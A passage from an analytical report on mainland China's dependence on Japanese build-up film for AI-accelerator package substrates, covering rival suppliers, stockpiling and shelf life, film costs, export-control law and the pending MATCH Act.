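| Wazam, CBF | Validation in September 2026, possibly small batches by November | Line in Hangzhou, size not given | Main mainland substrate makers, for testing |
| Wazam, CBF-RCC | Small batches | – | Phone camera motors |
| Nufeisi, NBF | Small batches | 6.5 million m² a year planned | Unnamed substrate and circuit-board makers |
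| Shengyi, Tianhe Defense, Wuhan Sanxuan, Yipasi | Development or small quantities | – | – |
| Hongchang, with WaferChem | Development | – | – |
| Sekisui Chemical (Japan) | Volume production | – | High-end FCBGA substrates |

A dash means no reliable figure or name is available. The November item puts China's self-sufficiency in build-up film at less than 5%, without explaining how the brokers calculated this or whether they counted copper-backed film. For accelerator substrates, the figure could well be close to zero.

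### Alternatives from Japan and Taiwan

Sekisui Chemical is the only company besides Ajinomoto known to supply film in volume for high-end FCBGA substrates. Its experience shows that another company can make a suitable film and get customers to accept it, but may still win little of the market. Diamond puts Sekisui's share at only about 5%. Customers evidently saw some value in a second supplier, but not enough to move much of their business.

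For a mainland substrate maker, Sekisui's film is the most realistic replacement if Ajinomoto alone cuts deliveries. It offers no protection if the Japanese government restricts both companies. The same applies to Taiyo Ink, another Japanese company that Shenwan Hongyuan names as a would-be rival.

WaferChem is outside Japan's direct control, but the broker groups it with the Chinese companies as trying to enter the market or producing small amounts. Its cooperation with Hongchang could eventually move some of its knowledge to the mainland. Taiwan's government might object, and WaferChem would still have to pass the same qualification as everyone else.

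Chinese film makers have one advantage over these rivals, which is that their customers have a reason to want them in particular. Ajinomoto had a similar advantage at the start, when a processor maker approached it, and its film was in chip packages about three years later. Wazam has already taken longer than that, but it faces much more demanding packages and has to displace a film that works, whereas Ajinomoto only had to improve on ink.

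### Where the resin and silica come from

A film made in Hangzhou may still depend on Japan for its ingredients. In both its annual report summary and its prospectus, Wazam says it is working with leading suppliers to replace key raw materials with Chinese ones and to find additional sources. This implies that some important ingredients are still foreign or come from too few suppliers, though the statement covers packaging materials as a group and doesn't mention CBF.

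A square metre of film 30 micrometres thick contains about 50 grams of resin and silica, so all the film the world used in 2024 contained only around 700 tonnes. China produces far more epoxy than that in a day, but film makers can't use ordinary epoxy. They need resin with very little chlorine, because chloride corrodes copper, and with molecules of a consistent size, so that every batch melts the same way. They also need the low-loss hardeners, in which Japanese chemical companies have a long lead.

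The small volumes are an obstacle. A chemical company that develops a special hardener for a Chinese film maker might sell a few tonnes of it a year, or none if the film fails its tests. This makes little commercial sense unless the company can also sell the hardener for high-speed circuit boards, which need similar low-loss resins in much larger amounts. Wazam and Shengyi have an advantage because they already buy resins for those boards.

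Chinese suppliers have better prospects in silica. Japan's Admatechs and Denka are established makers of fine spherical silica, but Novoray, in Jiangsu province, also makes spherical silica for electronic materials. A film maker could plausibly buy suitable powder in China if the supplier can keep out nearly all coarse grains.

A Chinese film maker would probably get its film through validation sooner by using Japanese ingredients, which have a proven record. But if Japan later withheld them, the film maker would have to change the recipe, and its customers would have to test the film again. Using Chinese ingredients from the start avoids that risk but makes qualification slower and less certain. Wazam has not disclosed whether it used Japanese or Chinese ingredients in the samples its customers are testing.

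Substrates also contain other Japanese materials. Makers often build the core from glass cloth and BT resin. Three Japanese companies hold more than 90% of the BT resin market, according to an estimate that Shenwan Hongyuan cites. The original patents have expired and other companies now make the resin, but the broker considers theirs lower in quality. Wazam also sells laminates for package substrates, which brought in $3.7 million in 2024, about 0.4% of the world market.

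## How dependent are mainland substrate makers on imported film, and could they stockpile it?

Mainland factories that make FCBGA substrates in volume almost certainly depend on Japanese film. They could easily afford to stockpile it, but getting Ajinomoto to deliver more than they use would be harder, as would using the film before it spoils.

### What Leading buys

Leading, Zhen Ding's subsidiary in Shenzhen, is the only mainland maker known to have published its film purchases. It says its FCBGA substrates use ABF, which it buys from an unnamed private Japanese company. The supplier also makes functional chemicals and activated carbon. That fits Ajinomoto Fine-Techno, the Ajinomoto subsidiary that produces the film, but the identification is an inference.

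| Period | Film purchases (RMB million) | Share of FCBGA revenue | Per panel sold (RMB) | Per panel of build-up output (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 83.1 | 15% | 1,216 | 186 |
| 2025 | 108.7 | 11% | 881 | 149 |
| January–March 2026 | 33.9 | 9% | 718 | 121 |

These purchases help to show how Leading counts its output. The earlier estimates of layer count and scrap assumed that it counts a panel again each time the panel goes through build-up. If so, the film it used in 2025, about 380,000 square metres, cost roughly RMB285 ($40) per square metre.

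GII Research puts the world market for the film at $514 million in 2024. Dividing that by the 14.2 million square metres reportedly used worldwide that year gives $36 per square metre, close to Leading's figure. If Leading had counted each panel only once and given it six passes, it would have paid about $7 per square metre. So the assumption looks sound, and the last column of the table is roughly the cost of film for one build-up pass.

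Leading does not seem to have been building up a large stock by early 2026. Its purchases grew more slowly than its output, whereas stockpiling would have made them grow faster. If a pass needs only RMB121 of film, the figure for early 2026, then Leading bought about RMB50 million more than it needed in 2024 and 2025, enough for a little over four months at the early-2026 rate. Some of that film may be in a freezer, but a new factory also wastes film on trials, and changes in film prices or grades could explain the rest.

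Leading reported no significant shortage of raw materials up to July 2026, a month before the news that Ajinomoto would cut deliveries to the mainland. Leading says it wants more suppliers for key materials, including ABF and laminates, but does not say it has qualified a second film.

### The other mainland makers

There are no comparable figures for Qunce, Shennan or Fastprint. If film took 11% of Qunce's FCBGA revenue, as it did at Leading in 2025, Qunce spent roughly RMB220 million on it. It may have spent less, because its higher margins suggest it charges more for its substrates.

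Qunce must buy most of its film from outside the group of its Taiwanese parent, Unimicron. It has capped its purchases of equipment and raw materials from the group's other companies at RMB50 million a year from 2026 to 2028. Even if it spent all of that on film, it would meet less than a quarter of its estimated need. A cut in deliveries to mainland customers would therefore probably affect Qunce even if Unimicron's factories in Taiwan were fully supplied.

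Fastprint needs very little film. If its Guangzhou subsidiary sold about 3,400 panels in 2025, they would have used about RMB3 million worth of film at Leading's ratio of passes to sales. Samples and scrap would add to that, but Fastprint could still easily afford several years' supply.

If the three largest mainland makers spent 9–11% of their combined FCBGA revenue on film in 2025, they bought roughly RMB400–500 million worth, or about a tenth of the world's supply.

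### How much film an accelerator needs

The cost of the film in one good substrate is

film cost = cost per pass × passes ÷ (substrates per panel × yield)

A substrate 100 millimetres square with 20 layers, including a two-layer core, needs nine passes. A 510 by 515 millimetre panel holds 25 of these substrates, ignoring margins and saw cuts. At RMB150 per panel for each pass, the film costs RMB54 per good substrate if all 25 are good and RMB108 if half are.

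The next table repeats the calculation for other substrates, with the layer counts and panel fits from earlier sections and an assumed two-layer core in each.

| Substrate | Passes | Substrates per panel | Film cost at 100% yield (RMB) | Film cost at 50% yield (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell size | 6 | 36 | 25 | 50 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra size | 8 | 18 | 67 | 133 |
| 100 mm square, 20 layers | 9 | 25 | 54 | 108 |
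| The same, with a 10 mm border around the panel | 9 | 16 | 84 | 169 |

The numbers in the last two columns are also the cost in millions of yuan for a million accelerators. If Huawei meets its reported 2026 target of 750,000 Ascend 950-series chips, and its older chips and other Chinese designers' chips add another 750,000, China will need substrates for about 1.5 million accelerators a year. At RMB108 per accelerator, the film would cost around RMB160 million.

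RMB150 is Leading's average price for all its products, and accelerators probably use more expensive grades. But even if the film cost three times as much and only 30% of the substrates were usable, the last row of the table would come to about RMB840, or $120, per accelerator. That is 0.4% of the lowest price Palliser gives for a Blackwell chip. A Chinese designer, or the government, could pay for years of film without much difficulty.

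The film would also take up little storage space. A million of the 100-millimetre substrates at a 50% yield would need about 380,000 square metres of film, the amount Leading used in 2025. If the film is 0.1 millimetres thick with its carrier and cover, its volume is 38 cubic metres, which would fit in one refrigerated shipping container if packed perfectly. Rolls and boxes waste space, so a few containers is more realistic.

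### How long the film keeps

The film spoils because it is only partly cured. The resin and hardener keep reacting in storage, so the film loses its ability to melt and flow into the gaps between copper lines. Suppliers of such films usually ask customers to keep them refrigerated or frozen and to use them within several months to a year. A particular Ajinomoto grade could have a shorter or longer limit.

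Cold slows the reaction a great deal. Chemists describe the effect with

reaction rate ∝ exp(−E ÷ RT)

where T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and E is the energy barrier of the reaction. With a barrier of 70 kilojoules per mole, a plausible value for an epoxy, one day at 25°C ages the resin as much as eight days at 5°C or 150 days at −20°C. At −40°C the reaction would be about 17 times slower again. A factory that wanted to keep film for years could therefore buy colder freezers, and the resin itself might survive.

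The film can still fail in other ways. Resin packed with silica is brittle when cold and may crack as the factory unrolls it. Moisture condenses on a roll opened before it has warmed up, and the cover may stick too firmly or too loosely after long storage. A supplier has little reason to guarantee film a customer has kept for three years, and an OSAT would be wary of mounting expensive dies on substrates made with it.

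Shelf life also limits how much film a factory can stock in normal operation. If the factory always uses its oldest film first, each roll in a stock of eight months' supply waits eight months before use. If film keeps for six months, the factory can hold somewhat less than six months' supply, because part of the shelf life passes before delivery. If deliveries stopped, it would run out or have to use expired film in less than half a year.

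A factory without an alternative would try the expired film. It could measure how well the resin still melts, laminate some test panels and use the rolls that pass. This would probably make the stock last months longer, but with more scrap and some risk of failures in the field. Chinese accelerator designers with no other source might accept that.

Film stockpiled for today's accelerators may also be of little use for later ones. A new accelerator with faster links may need film with lower losses than the film in the freezer, and different designs use different thicknesses. The factory could still use up the old film in substrates for PCs or cars.

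### Turning film into finished substrates

A substrate maker can avoid most of the shelf-life problem by using the film soon after it arrives and storing the finished substrates, because the cured resin no longer ages in the same way. The substrates absorb moisture and their metal finish slowly oxidises, but they typically keep for a year or more in sealed, dry packs, and an OSAT can bake out moisture before use.

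A six-month supply of film for Leading, at its early-2026 rate, would be enough for 560,000 build-up passes and would cost about RMB68 million. If Leading used all of it for 100-millimetre, 20-layer substrates with a 50% yield, it would make about 780,000 good ones, slightly more than Huawei's reported target for 2026. Leading would have to turn away its other FCBGA customers for those six months. Its Taiwanese owner might refuse, and the calculation assumes all the film is of a suitable grade.

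A stock of finished substrates costs more than a stock of film. At the earlier estimates of RMB220 to RMB2,200 for a good Blackwell-size substrate, 750,000 of them would cost RMB165 million to RMB1.65 billion. A company of Huawei's size could still afford that, but each substrate fits only one chip design, and moving a row of bumps or adding a memory stack makes the old substrates worthless. Finished substrates are therefore a good reserve only for a chip already in volume production.

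### Whether Ajinomoto would sell enough

The maker also has to get the extra film. To build up six months' stock over a year, it must buy 50% more than it uses. Ajinomoto supplies nearly all the film and can compare each customer's orders with its likely output, so it would probably notice the increase. The maker can't hide the order by splitting it among dozens of traders, as it might with copper or ordinary epoxy.

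Other buyers are also trying to secure supply. Zuhair reports in *The Seasoning Company Behind Your Food Flavors* that the largest cloud companies are prepaying to help Ajinomoto add film lines, and expects only a few buyers to get all they need. In *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, Wang (2026) expects the substrate shortage to last for years and make access to advanced processors uneven. A mainland maker with a modest share of the market is in a weak position to ask for a reserve on top of its normal orders.

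Ajinomoto is less worried about supply. In June its chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, who helped develop the film in the 1990s, said existing capacity could meet demand through 2030, according to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026). The company is expanding anyway. It opened a plant in Gunma in 2025 and will invest there in stages through 2030, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary*. It makes the liquid resin mixture itself and leaves the other production steps to contractors, which helps explain why it can add capacity so cheaply.

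Ajinomoto is buying land in Gifu prefecture for its next plant for about ¥1.2 billion, and plans to start construction in 2028 and production in 2032, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). It would presumably move faster if it expected to run out of film in the next two years.

Nakamura's statement is hard to reconcile with the forecast, which 中财网 took from brokers' research, that demand will reach 41.2 million square metres in 2028. Palliser expects Ajinomoto to expand its capacity by 50% by 2030. For the expanded capacity to cover 95% of the brokers' figure, Ajinomoto would have needed capacity for about 26 million square metres beforehand, nearly twice the most it could have sold in 2024. Either about half its capacity was idle that year, which is possible after a slump, or the brokers' forecast is too high. The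 forecast is more likely to be too high, because GII Research expects the market to grow by only about 11% a year in value from 2026 to 2032.

If film is not scarce overall, the 30% cut that James reported in August needs another explanation. His headline links the timing to Beijing's curbs on rare-earth exports, which suggests a political motive, but Ajinomoto is not known to have confirmed the cut or given a reason. Some grades may also be short even if total capacity is ample. Or Ajinomoto may be holding back film from customers it suspects of hoarding, in which case attempts to stockpile would have contributed to the cut.

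The effect of a 30% cut depends on the baseline Ajinomoto uses. If Leading got 30% less film than it was using in early 2026, it could run 70% as many passes as it did then. If the cut were from its average deliveries in 2025, it could run only about 45% as many, because its output grew by more than half in the meantime. Any allocation based on past purchases would affect growing factories most.

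At full load, Leading's existing Shenzhen plant and the second one it is equipping would together need 3.5 million square metres of film a year, about nine times what the company used in 2025 and a quarter of what the world used in 2024. New mainland substrate plants therefore increase dependence on Ajinomoto until another film qualifies, and they would use up any stockpile faster.

### Would higher prices matter?

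Reports about the film's price conflict, and it is unclear what customers now pay. TechNews' *激進投資機構看好味之素壟斷地位，喊 ABF 應調漲逾 30%* (2026) says that Palliser urged Ajinomoto in March to raise prices and suggested an increase of over 30%. DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* later reported that the company had told substrate makers of a 30% increase from the third quarter. But Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* treats the increase as a market rumour, and Digital Today reports that Ajinomoto is putting expansion ahead of price rises.

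A 30% rise in film prices would hurt Leading's profits without threatening its production. Film cost 9% of its FCBGA revenue in early 2026, so the increase would cut about 2.7 percentage points from a gross margin of only 7.5%. Leading could probably recover the money, since Wccftech also reports that FCBGA substrate prices are rising 5–10% in the second half of 2026.

Ajinomoto has good commercial reasons not to charge as much as it could for the film. Its margin is already over 50%, according to Quartr, up from 30% in the 2018 financial year. A large price rise would encourage substrate makers everywhere to test a rival's film, whereas a supply cut aimed at the mainland would encourage only mainland makers to do so.

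### Other imported materials and machines

Film is one of several Japanese materials in a mainland substrate. Four of Leading's five largest suppliers in 2025 were Japanese, and they accounted for 25% of its purchases. Film made up about a quarter of that. The amounts below cover all of Leading's substrates, not just FCBGA.

| Material | Where Leading's main suppliers are based | Purchases in 2025 (RMB million) | Possible mainland sources |
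|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up film | Japan | 109 | Wazam, Nufeisi and others, in tests or small batches |
| Core laminate and prepreg | Japan | 227 | Shengyi, Wazam |
| Solder resist | Japan | 93 | Rongda, mainly for ordinary circuit boards |
| Gold salt for surface finishes | Mainland China | 283 | Already domestic |

Prepreg is glass cloth soaked in partly cured resin, used to bond boards together. One of the two Japanese suppliers of laminate and prepreg is a trading company, so some of its goods may come from elsewhere. Leading also bought laminate and prepreg from a South Korean company in 2023. The description of the solder-resist supplier fits Taiyo Holdings, the parent of Taiyo Ink.

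Leading buys some of its plating and other process chemicals from a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed company, a description that fits Atotech, which the US company MKS owns. Leading paid the supplier RMB50 million in 2024. Skychem, a mainland company, makes similar chemicals, but a substrate maker that changes its plating bath has to retest the copper's adhesion and reliability.

Mainland substrate makers also depend, less visibly, on Japan for the glass cloth inside the core. Large substrates need cloth that expands very little when heated, and Nittobo of Japan leads that market. Its newest challenger, Asahi Kasei, is also Japanese; DIGITIMES reported in April 2026 that it was entering the market for low-expansion cloth for AI chips. Grace Fabric and Taishan Fiberglass make low-expansion cloth in mainland China, so domestic laminates could eventually do without Japanese cloth, but changing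 the cloth in a core means testing for warpage again.

Laminate is also getting more expensive. DIGITIMES reported that Panasonic raised its laminate and prepreg prices in September 2026, for the second time that year. Cured core laminate keeps much better than film, so a substrate maker can store it more easily. Prepreg is only partly cured and liquid solder resist is uncured, so both have limited shelf lives.

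Substrate makers also depend on imported machines. Leading buys its main equipment from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and mainland China. Japanese companies such as Ushio and Canon make steppers for fine patterns, and Mitsubishi Electric and Via Mechanics make laser drills. A factory can keep using the machines it has for years if it can get spare parts and service, whereas it needs new film every few months. Restrictions on machines would therefore mainly affect expansion, such as Leading's second plant, where it was still installing equipment in July 2026.

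Mainland suppliers are stronger in machines than in film. Circuit Fabology makes machines that draw wiring patterns directly with light, and had 15% of the world market for such machines for circuit boards in 2024, according to Lee's *Circuit Fabology Hong Kong IPO*. Han's CNC makes laser drills. Most of this equipment goes into making ordinary circuit boards, where lines are wider and alignment is easier, so market share alone doesn't prove that Circuit Fabology's machines can replace a Japanese stepper on a 9/12 μm substrate. But a substrate maker can test a new machine beside an old one and move production over gradually.

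## Which export controls already reach substrates and films?

No US, Japanese, Taiwanese or European export-control list appears to name FCBGA substrates or build-up film. US rules can still cover a substrate for a Huawei chip, because they depend on who will use a product as well as what it is. Japan has the most direct control over film, but its law normally requires a licence only if the film is linked to weapons or military use.

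### What the US control list covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These apply to goods from the United States and to some foreign goods that contain US parts or are made with US technology. The regulations include the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive goods, software and technology by their technical properties. If the regulations cover an item but the list doesn't, a company can normally export it to China without a licence, unless the buyer or intended use is restricted.

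The word "substrate" on the list means a wafer or crystal of a material such as silicon carbide. Package substrates are closer to circuit boards, which the United States controls mainly when they are for military equipment.

Two entries come closer to covering build-up film. One covers certain heat-resistant resins that can still melt, in forms that include film. Bismaleimide, an ingredient of BT resin, is one of these resins. The other covers some polyimide sheets but exempts copper-coated sheets meant for circuit boards. Build-up film is mostly epoxy, so it normally falls outside both entries. A film containing a lot of bismaleimide could be harder to classify.

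Most machines in a substrate factory also fall outside the strictest entries. The main lithography entry covers machines that pattern wafers with features of about 45 nanometres or less, and a 9-micrometre substrate line is 200 times as wide. An entry for laser-cutting machines covers only those with at least two rotary axes, which a drill for flat panels doesn't need. Some substrate equipment may fall under a broader entry for less advanced electronics-making machines, which need a licence for military customers in China but not for most other Chinese customers. A US supplier would therefore have more to check before selling such a machine to Shennan, which a state-owned aviation group controls, than to a purely commercial maker.

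### US rules that depend on the customer

BIS put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019. An ordinary listing requires sellers to get a licence before supplying the company with anything covered by the US regulations. It would not normally affect Japanese film or Chinese-made substrates, because neither comes from the United States.

In 2020 BIS extended the restriction on Huawei to many foreign goods through a foreign direct product rule. It treats a foreign product as subject to US law if US technology helped to make it. The rule has two conditions:

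1. The item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a factory where an essential machine is such a product. Test equipment can count as essential.
2. Huawei is a party to the sale, or the seller knows that the item will go into, or help to make, something that Huawei produces, buys or orders.

If both conditions hold, the seller needs a US licence wherever it is based, even if the item isn't on the Commerce Control List. BIS will usually refuse the licence.

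A substrate could easily meet the first condition. The relevant categories include technology for fairly ordinary machines that make and test electronics, so one US-designed inspection or electrical-test system might be enough. Some mainland plants may not have such a machine. All of Leading's main equipment comes from Asia, but a machine made there can still be based on US technology.

The second condition is easier to apply to substrates than to film because a substrate maker works from a design for one particular chip. It may not know the designer's name if the order comes through an OSAT, but BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese designer, Sophgo, after a TSMC-made die was found in a Huawei accelerator. A substrate maker could face a similar problem with a customer that hides who the product is for.

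Film is the same for every customer until the substrate factory drills and plates it, so Ajinomoto may know that a factory has AI customers without knowing which chip a particular roll will end up under. Film might also fail the first condition, since the contractors that coat and dry it may have no US-derived machine that qualifies. A US-designed instrument for measuring signal loss could conceivably qualify if film production requires it.

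BIS applied a similar rule to Cambricon in December 2022. A third rule covers supercomputers in China, whoever designed the chips. It applies to systems with at least 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing power (or 100 petaflops at 64 bits) in a space of about 1,200 cubic metres. About 2,000 accelerators that each deliver 100 teraflops at 32 bits would reach the 32-bit threshold. A substrate maker could need a licence if it knew its product was for such a system, but it seldom knows which data centre a chip will end up in.

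### The December 2024 rules on memory and packaging

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls. The controls on packaging equipment cover steps above the substrate, such as making the vertical connections through silicon in stacked memory and some interposers. Substrate makers drill holes in resin, so these controls don't cover their laser drills.

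The same package included another foreign direct product rule for certain Chinese chip factories. That rule covers equipment, not materials such as film. It exempts shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and several other countries, but not from Taiwan.

BIS also restricts supplies to factories in China that make advanced chips, roughly logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre class or better and comparable memory. This restriction can cover any item subject to US rules, including chemicals and spare parts, but it doesn't generally apply to sites that only package or test chips. A substrate factory makes no chips, so supplying substrates for advanced chips doesn't bring it under this rule.

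### Japan's control over film

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act allows the government to require export licences on security grounds. A Cabinet order lists the goods in 15 categories, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issues the licences. Much of the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate controls on weapons and civilian goods with military uses. The entries for heat-resistant resins also come from the Arrangement, so they do not cover ordinary epoxy film in Japan either.

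Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in July 2023 but did not name package substrates or build-up film. METI had published the proposal at the end of March, less than four months earlier. Adding film could be similarly quick if the government wanted to, though officials would have to define the film narrowly enough to exclude ordinary plastic sheet.

A sixteenth category, the catch-all, covers most industrial goods outside the first 15, including plastic film. Exporters to China need a licence for these goods mainly in two situations. The first is when they learn that the goods may help to develop or make weapons of mass destruction, or find other warning signs about the buyer. The second is when METI notifies them that they need a licence because the ministry suspects such a use or a use in conventional weapons. In October 2025 Japan extended exporters' own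 duty to check for conventional-weapons uses, but only for specified higher-risk goods, which do not appear to include film.

An order from a commercial substrate factory would not normally trigger either test. Japan has no equivalent of the US rule for Huawei, and a company's presence on the US Entity List does not by itself mean that exports to it from Japan need a licence. METI could write to Ajinomoto about a particular customer without changing the law, but it would need grounds to suspect a weapons-related use. If the aim were to slow Chinese AI in general, adding a new entry to Japan's export control list would be more suitable.

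Ajinomoto can sell less film without a government order, so the 30% cut reported in August 2026 is not evidence of a Japanese export control. METI is not known to have ordered the cut.

### Taiwan and the European Union

Taiwan's controls matter because Taiwanese companies own two of the largest mainland substrate businesses. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export "strategic high-tech commodities", which are listed in a catalogue based largely on the European one. In June 2025 the government added 601 organisations to its list of restricted customers, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Taiwanese exporters now need a permit to supply them.

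This rule applies to exports from Taiwan. It doesn't cover a substrate that a Taiwanese-owned factory makes in Shenzhen and sells within mainland China. It could cover the finished substrates that Qunce buys from Unimicron's other companies. If one of those came from Taiwan and the exporter knew it was for Huawei, the shipment could need a permit, even though an identical substrate made in Qunce's own factories would not.

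Taiwan also reviews its companies' investments in the mainland and protects certain key technologies. These powers could affect the owner of a mainland plant, for example when it wants to invest more or transfer a process, but they do not ban the plant's sales.

AT&S, the Austrian owner of the Chongqing plant, is subject to the European Union's dual-use regulation, which Austrian authorities enforce. The regulation does not list package substrates or build-up film, but it has catch-all controls on unlisted goods for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in countries under an arms embargo. The military-use control is less predictable for China because EU governments have applied their 1989 arms embargo differently. A sale from Chongqing to another Chinese city is not an export from the EU. Technical help or design data sent from Austria could be covered, but generally only if it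 concerned listed goods or a prohibited use.

### One substrate for a Huawei accelerator

Suppose Ajinomoto sells film from Japan to a Taiwanese-owned factory in Shenzhen. The factory uses the film in a substrate and sells the substrate to a mainland OSAT, which uses it to package an accelerator for Huawei. No particular factory is publicly known to have made such a sale.

| Step | Who has jurisdiction | What would trigger a licence |
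|---|---|---|
| Film leaves Japan | Japan, and possibly the United States | A weapons-related use or METI notice; under US rules, US-derived production and knowledge that the film is for a Huawei product |
| Factory makes the substrate | China | Production alone needs no Japanese or Taiwanese export licence |
| Substrate goes to the OSAT | China, and probably the United States | US-derived production and knowledge that the substrate is for Huawei |
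| OSAT packages the accelerator | China, and the United States for any dies or memory under its rules | Supply of controlled parts, or work on a chip made in breach of US rules |
| Accelerator goes to Huawei | China, and probably the United States | Huawei is the customer and US technology helped to make the chip |

Ajinomoto would probably need no licence to sell film to a Chinese substrate factory if it knew only that the factory supplied several customers. That could change if the factory ordered a special batch and said it was for a Huawei accelerator. Ajinomoto would then have to find out whether its film met the US technology condition, even though Japan had allowed the export.

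Japan has little direct control over the film after it arrives. It could set end-use conditions, but only if it required a licence for the film. Taiwan also has less power over a Taiwanese-owned company's sale in Shenzhen than over an export from Taipei.

US law is most likely to apply when the factory delivers the substrate to the OSAT. BIS can regulate a transfer within China if the item is subject to its rules. The factory would need a licence if a relevant machine or technology had a US origin and the factory knew the substrate was for Huawei. China could order the factory not to comply with the US restriction, which would leave it with conflicting legal duties.

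SJ Semiconductor, one of the OSATs expanding into AI work, has been on the Entity List since 2020, so supplying it with an item subject to US rules can require a licence whoever the final customer is. If the OSAT is not listed, the seller has to look more closely at the chip designer and the intended use.

US law may restrict the packaging of a chip even if it doesn't cover the substrate. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were probably made in violation of US controls. A separate rule prohibits knowingly dealing in items involved in a violation, and companies that knowingly handle these chips, including OSATs that package them, could break it.

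If the OSAT were in Taiwan, the finished package would have to leave Taiwan to reach Huawei, so Taiwan's restricted-customer rule would require a second permit. A purely mainland route avoids this permit.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April as H.R. 8170, would press allied countries to copy US controls on chipmaking equipment. If they missed the deadline, the United States would extend its jurisdiction to more of their exports. Supporters describe the bill mainly as a way to restrict machines. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast emphasised the "machines and parts" needed to make advanced chips.

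On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8. In June the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered another version for the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as this version is titled, differs from the April bill in several ways that matter to substrate makers.

| Provision | April bill | June amendment |
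|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension | 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension |
| Materials in the equipment controls | Chipmaking materials that already need a licence | Not named |
| Components in the equipment controls | Parts for covered chipmaking machines | Parts for covered chipmaking machines |
| Factories facing broader supply controls | Makers of advanced chips, factories tied to named companies including Huawei, and Chinese toolmakers | Makers of advanced chips, certain already restricted chip companies, and Chinese toolmakers |
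| Factories working at Huawei's direction | Covered | No separate provision |

In both versions, "components" refers to parts of chipmaking machines, not parts of an accelerator such as its substrate. The April bill's reference to materials also appears too narrow to cover ordinary build-up film, because the film does not normally need a licence for China. But the bill refers to a licence for "any destination in a country of concern", and those countries include Cuba and North Korea, for which the United States requires licences for nearly everything. A very literal reading could therefore cover more materials than Congress probably intended.

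The April bill could have had a much larger effect through its rules on factories. It would have restricted shipments of nearly all goods with a US connection, including materials, to covered factories. A factory "manufacturing at the direction of" Huawei could be covered even if a foreign company owned it. The bill exempted existing foreign-owned plants from its rules on advanced-chip factories, but not from the Huawei provision.

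A Taiwanese-owned substrate factory that made a product to Huawei's design might have lost access to film if the film met the bill's broad test for a US connection. The outcome is less clear if an OSAT gave the instructions and Huawei never dealt with the factory. The bill also covered factories that had previously worked at Huawei's direction, so stopping the orders might not have ended the restriction.

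The June amendment removes that route. An ordinary substrate factory does not make advanced chips or chipmaking tools, so it would usually not count as a covered factory. Film could still be restricted if it were going to a covered site, such as one of SMIC's. The amendment also exempts existing plants with foreign owners and operators from its countrywide equipment controls. The owner of a plant still under construction might have to argue that it "existed" when the law took effect.

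The MATCH Act was not law on 4 December 2026. Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version in April with three other senators (U.S. Senate, *S. 4281*, 2026). In July, Senator Banks' office carried a report that the Senate planned to add the measure to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

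Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last the bills needed to join the defence package. The final text had not been published. Faisal reports a 150-day deadline for allies, which matches the April bill rather than the June amendment, so Congress may not pass the June wording. If the president signed a law with that deadline in late December, allies would have until about late May 2027.

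Negotiators have reportedly softened the rules on servicing restricted equipment in China. Companies would need US permission to do the work, which an earlier version would have banned. The Dutch government still objects. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

### Official proposals on substrates and film

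Neither the April bill nor the June amendment names package substrates or build-up film, and no government is publicly known to have proposed an export control that does. A proposal could still affect them through broad terms such as "materials" or "applicable items".

Two US measures would help build a supply of substrates outside China, but they would not restrict sales to China. In November 2024 the Commerce Department announced up to $300 million for research into advanced substrates and their materials. A 2023 House bill, the Protecting Circuit Boards and Substrates Act, proposed $3 billion in support for the industry and a 25% tax credit for buying US-made products.

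## Would cutting off substrates or films hold back Chinese accelerators?

A partial cut in film or substrates would probably not reduce Chinese accelerator output in 2026 or 2027, because memory already limits that output and accelerators need only a small share of the film that mainland factories buy. A complete ban on both could cause a serious shortage that lasted until a Chinese film was good enough. No government has proposed either measure, so these are inferences from production figures, film use and qualification times.

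### What limits output now

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based the estimate on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei can get, because HBM is the scarcest part.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
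| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one in six of these chips uses Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM this year. A substrate shortage would reduce output only if Huawei had fewer usable substrates than sets of HBM.

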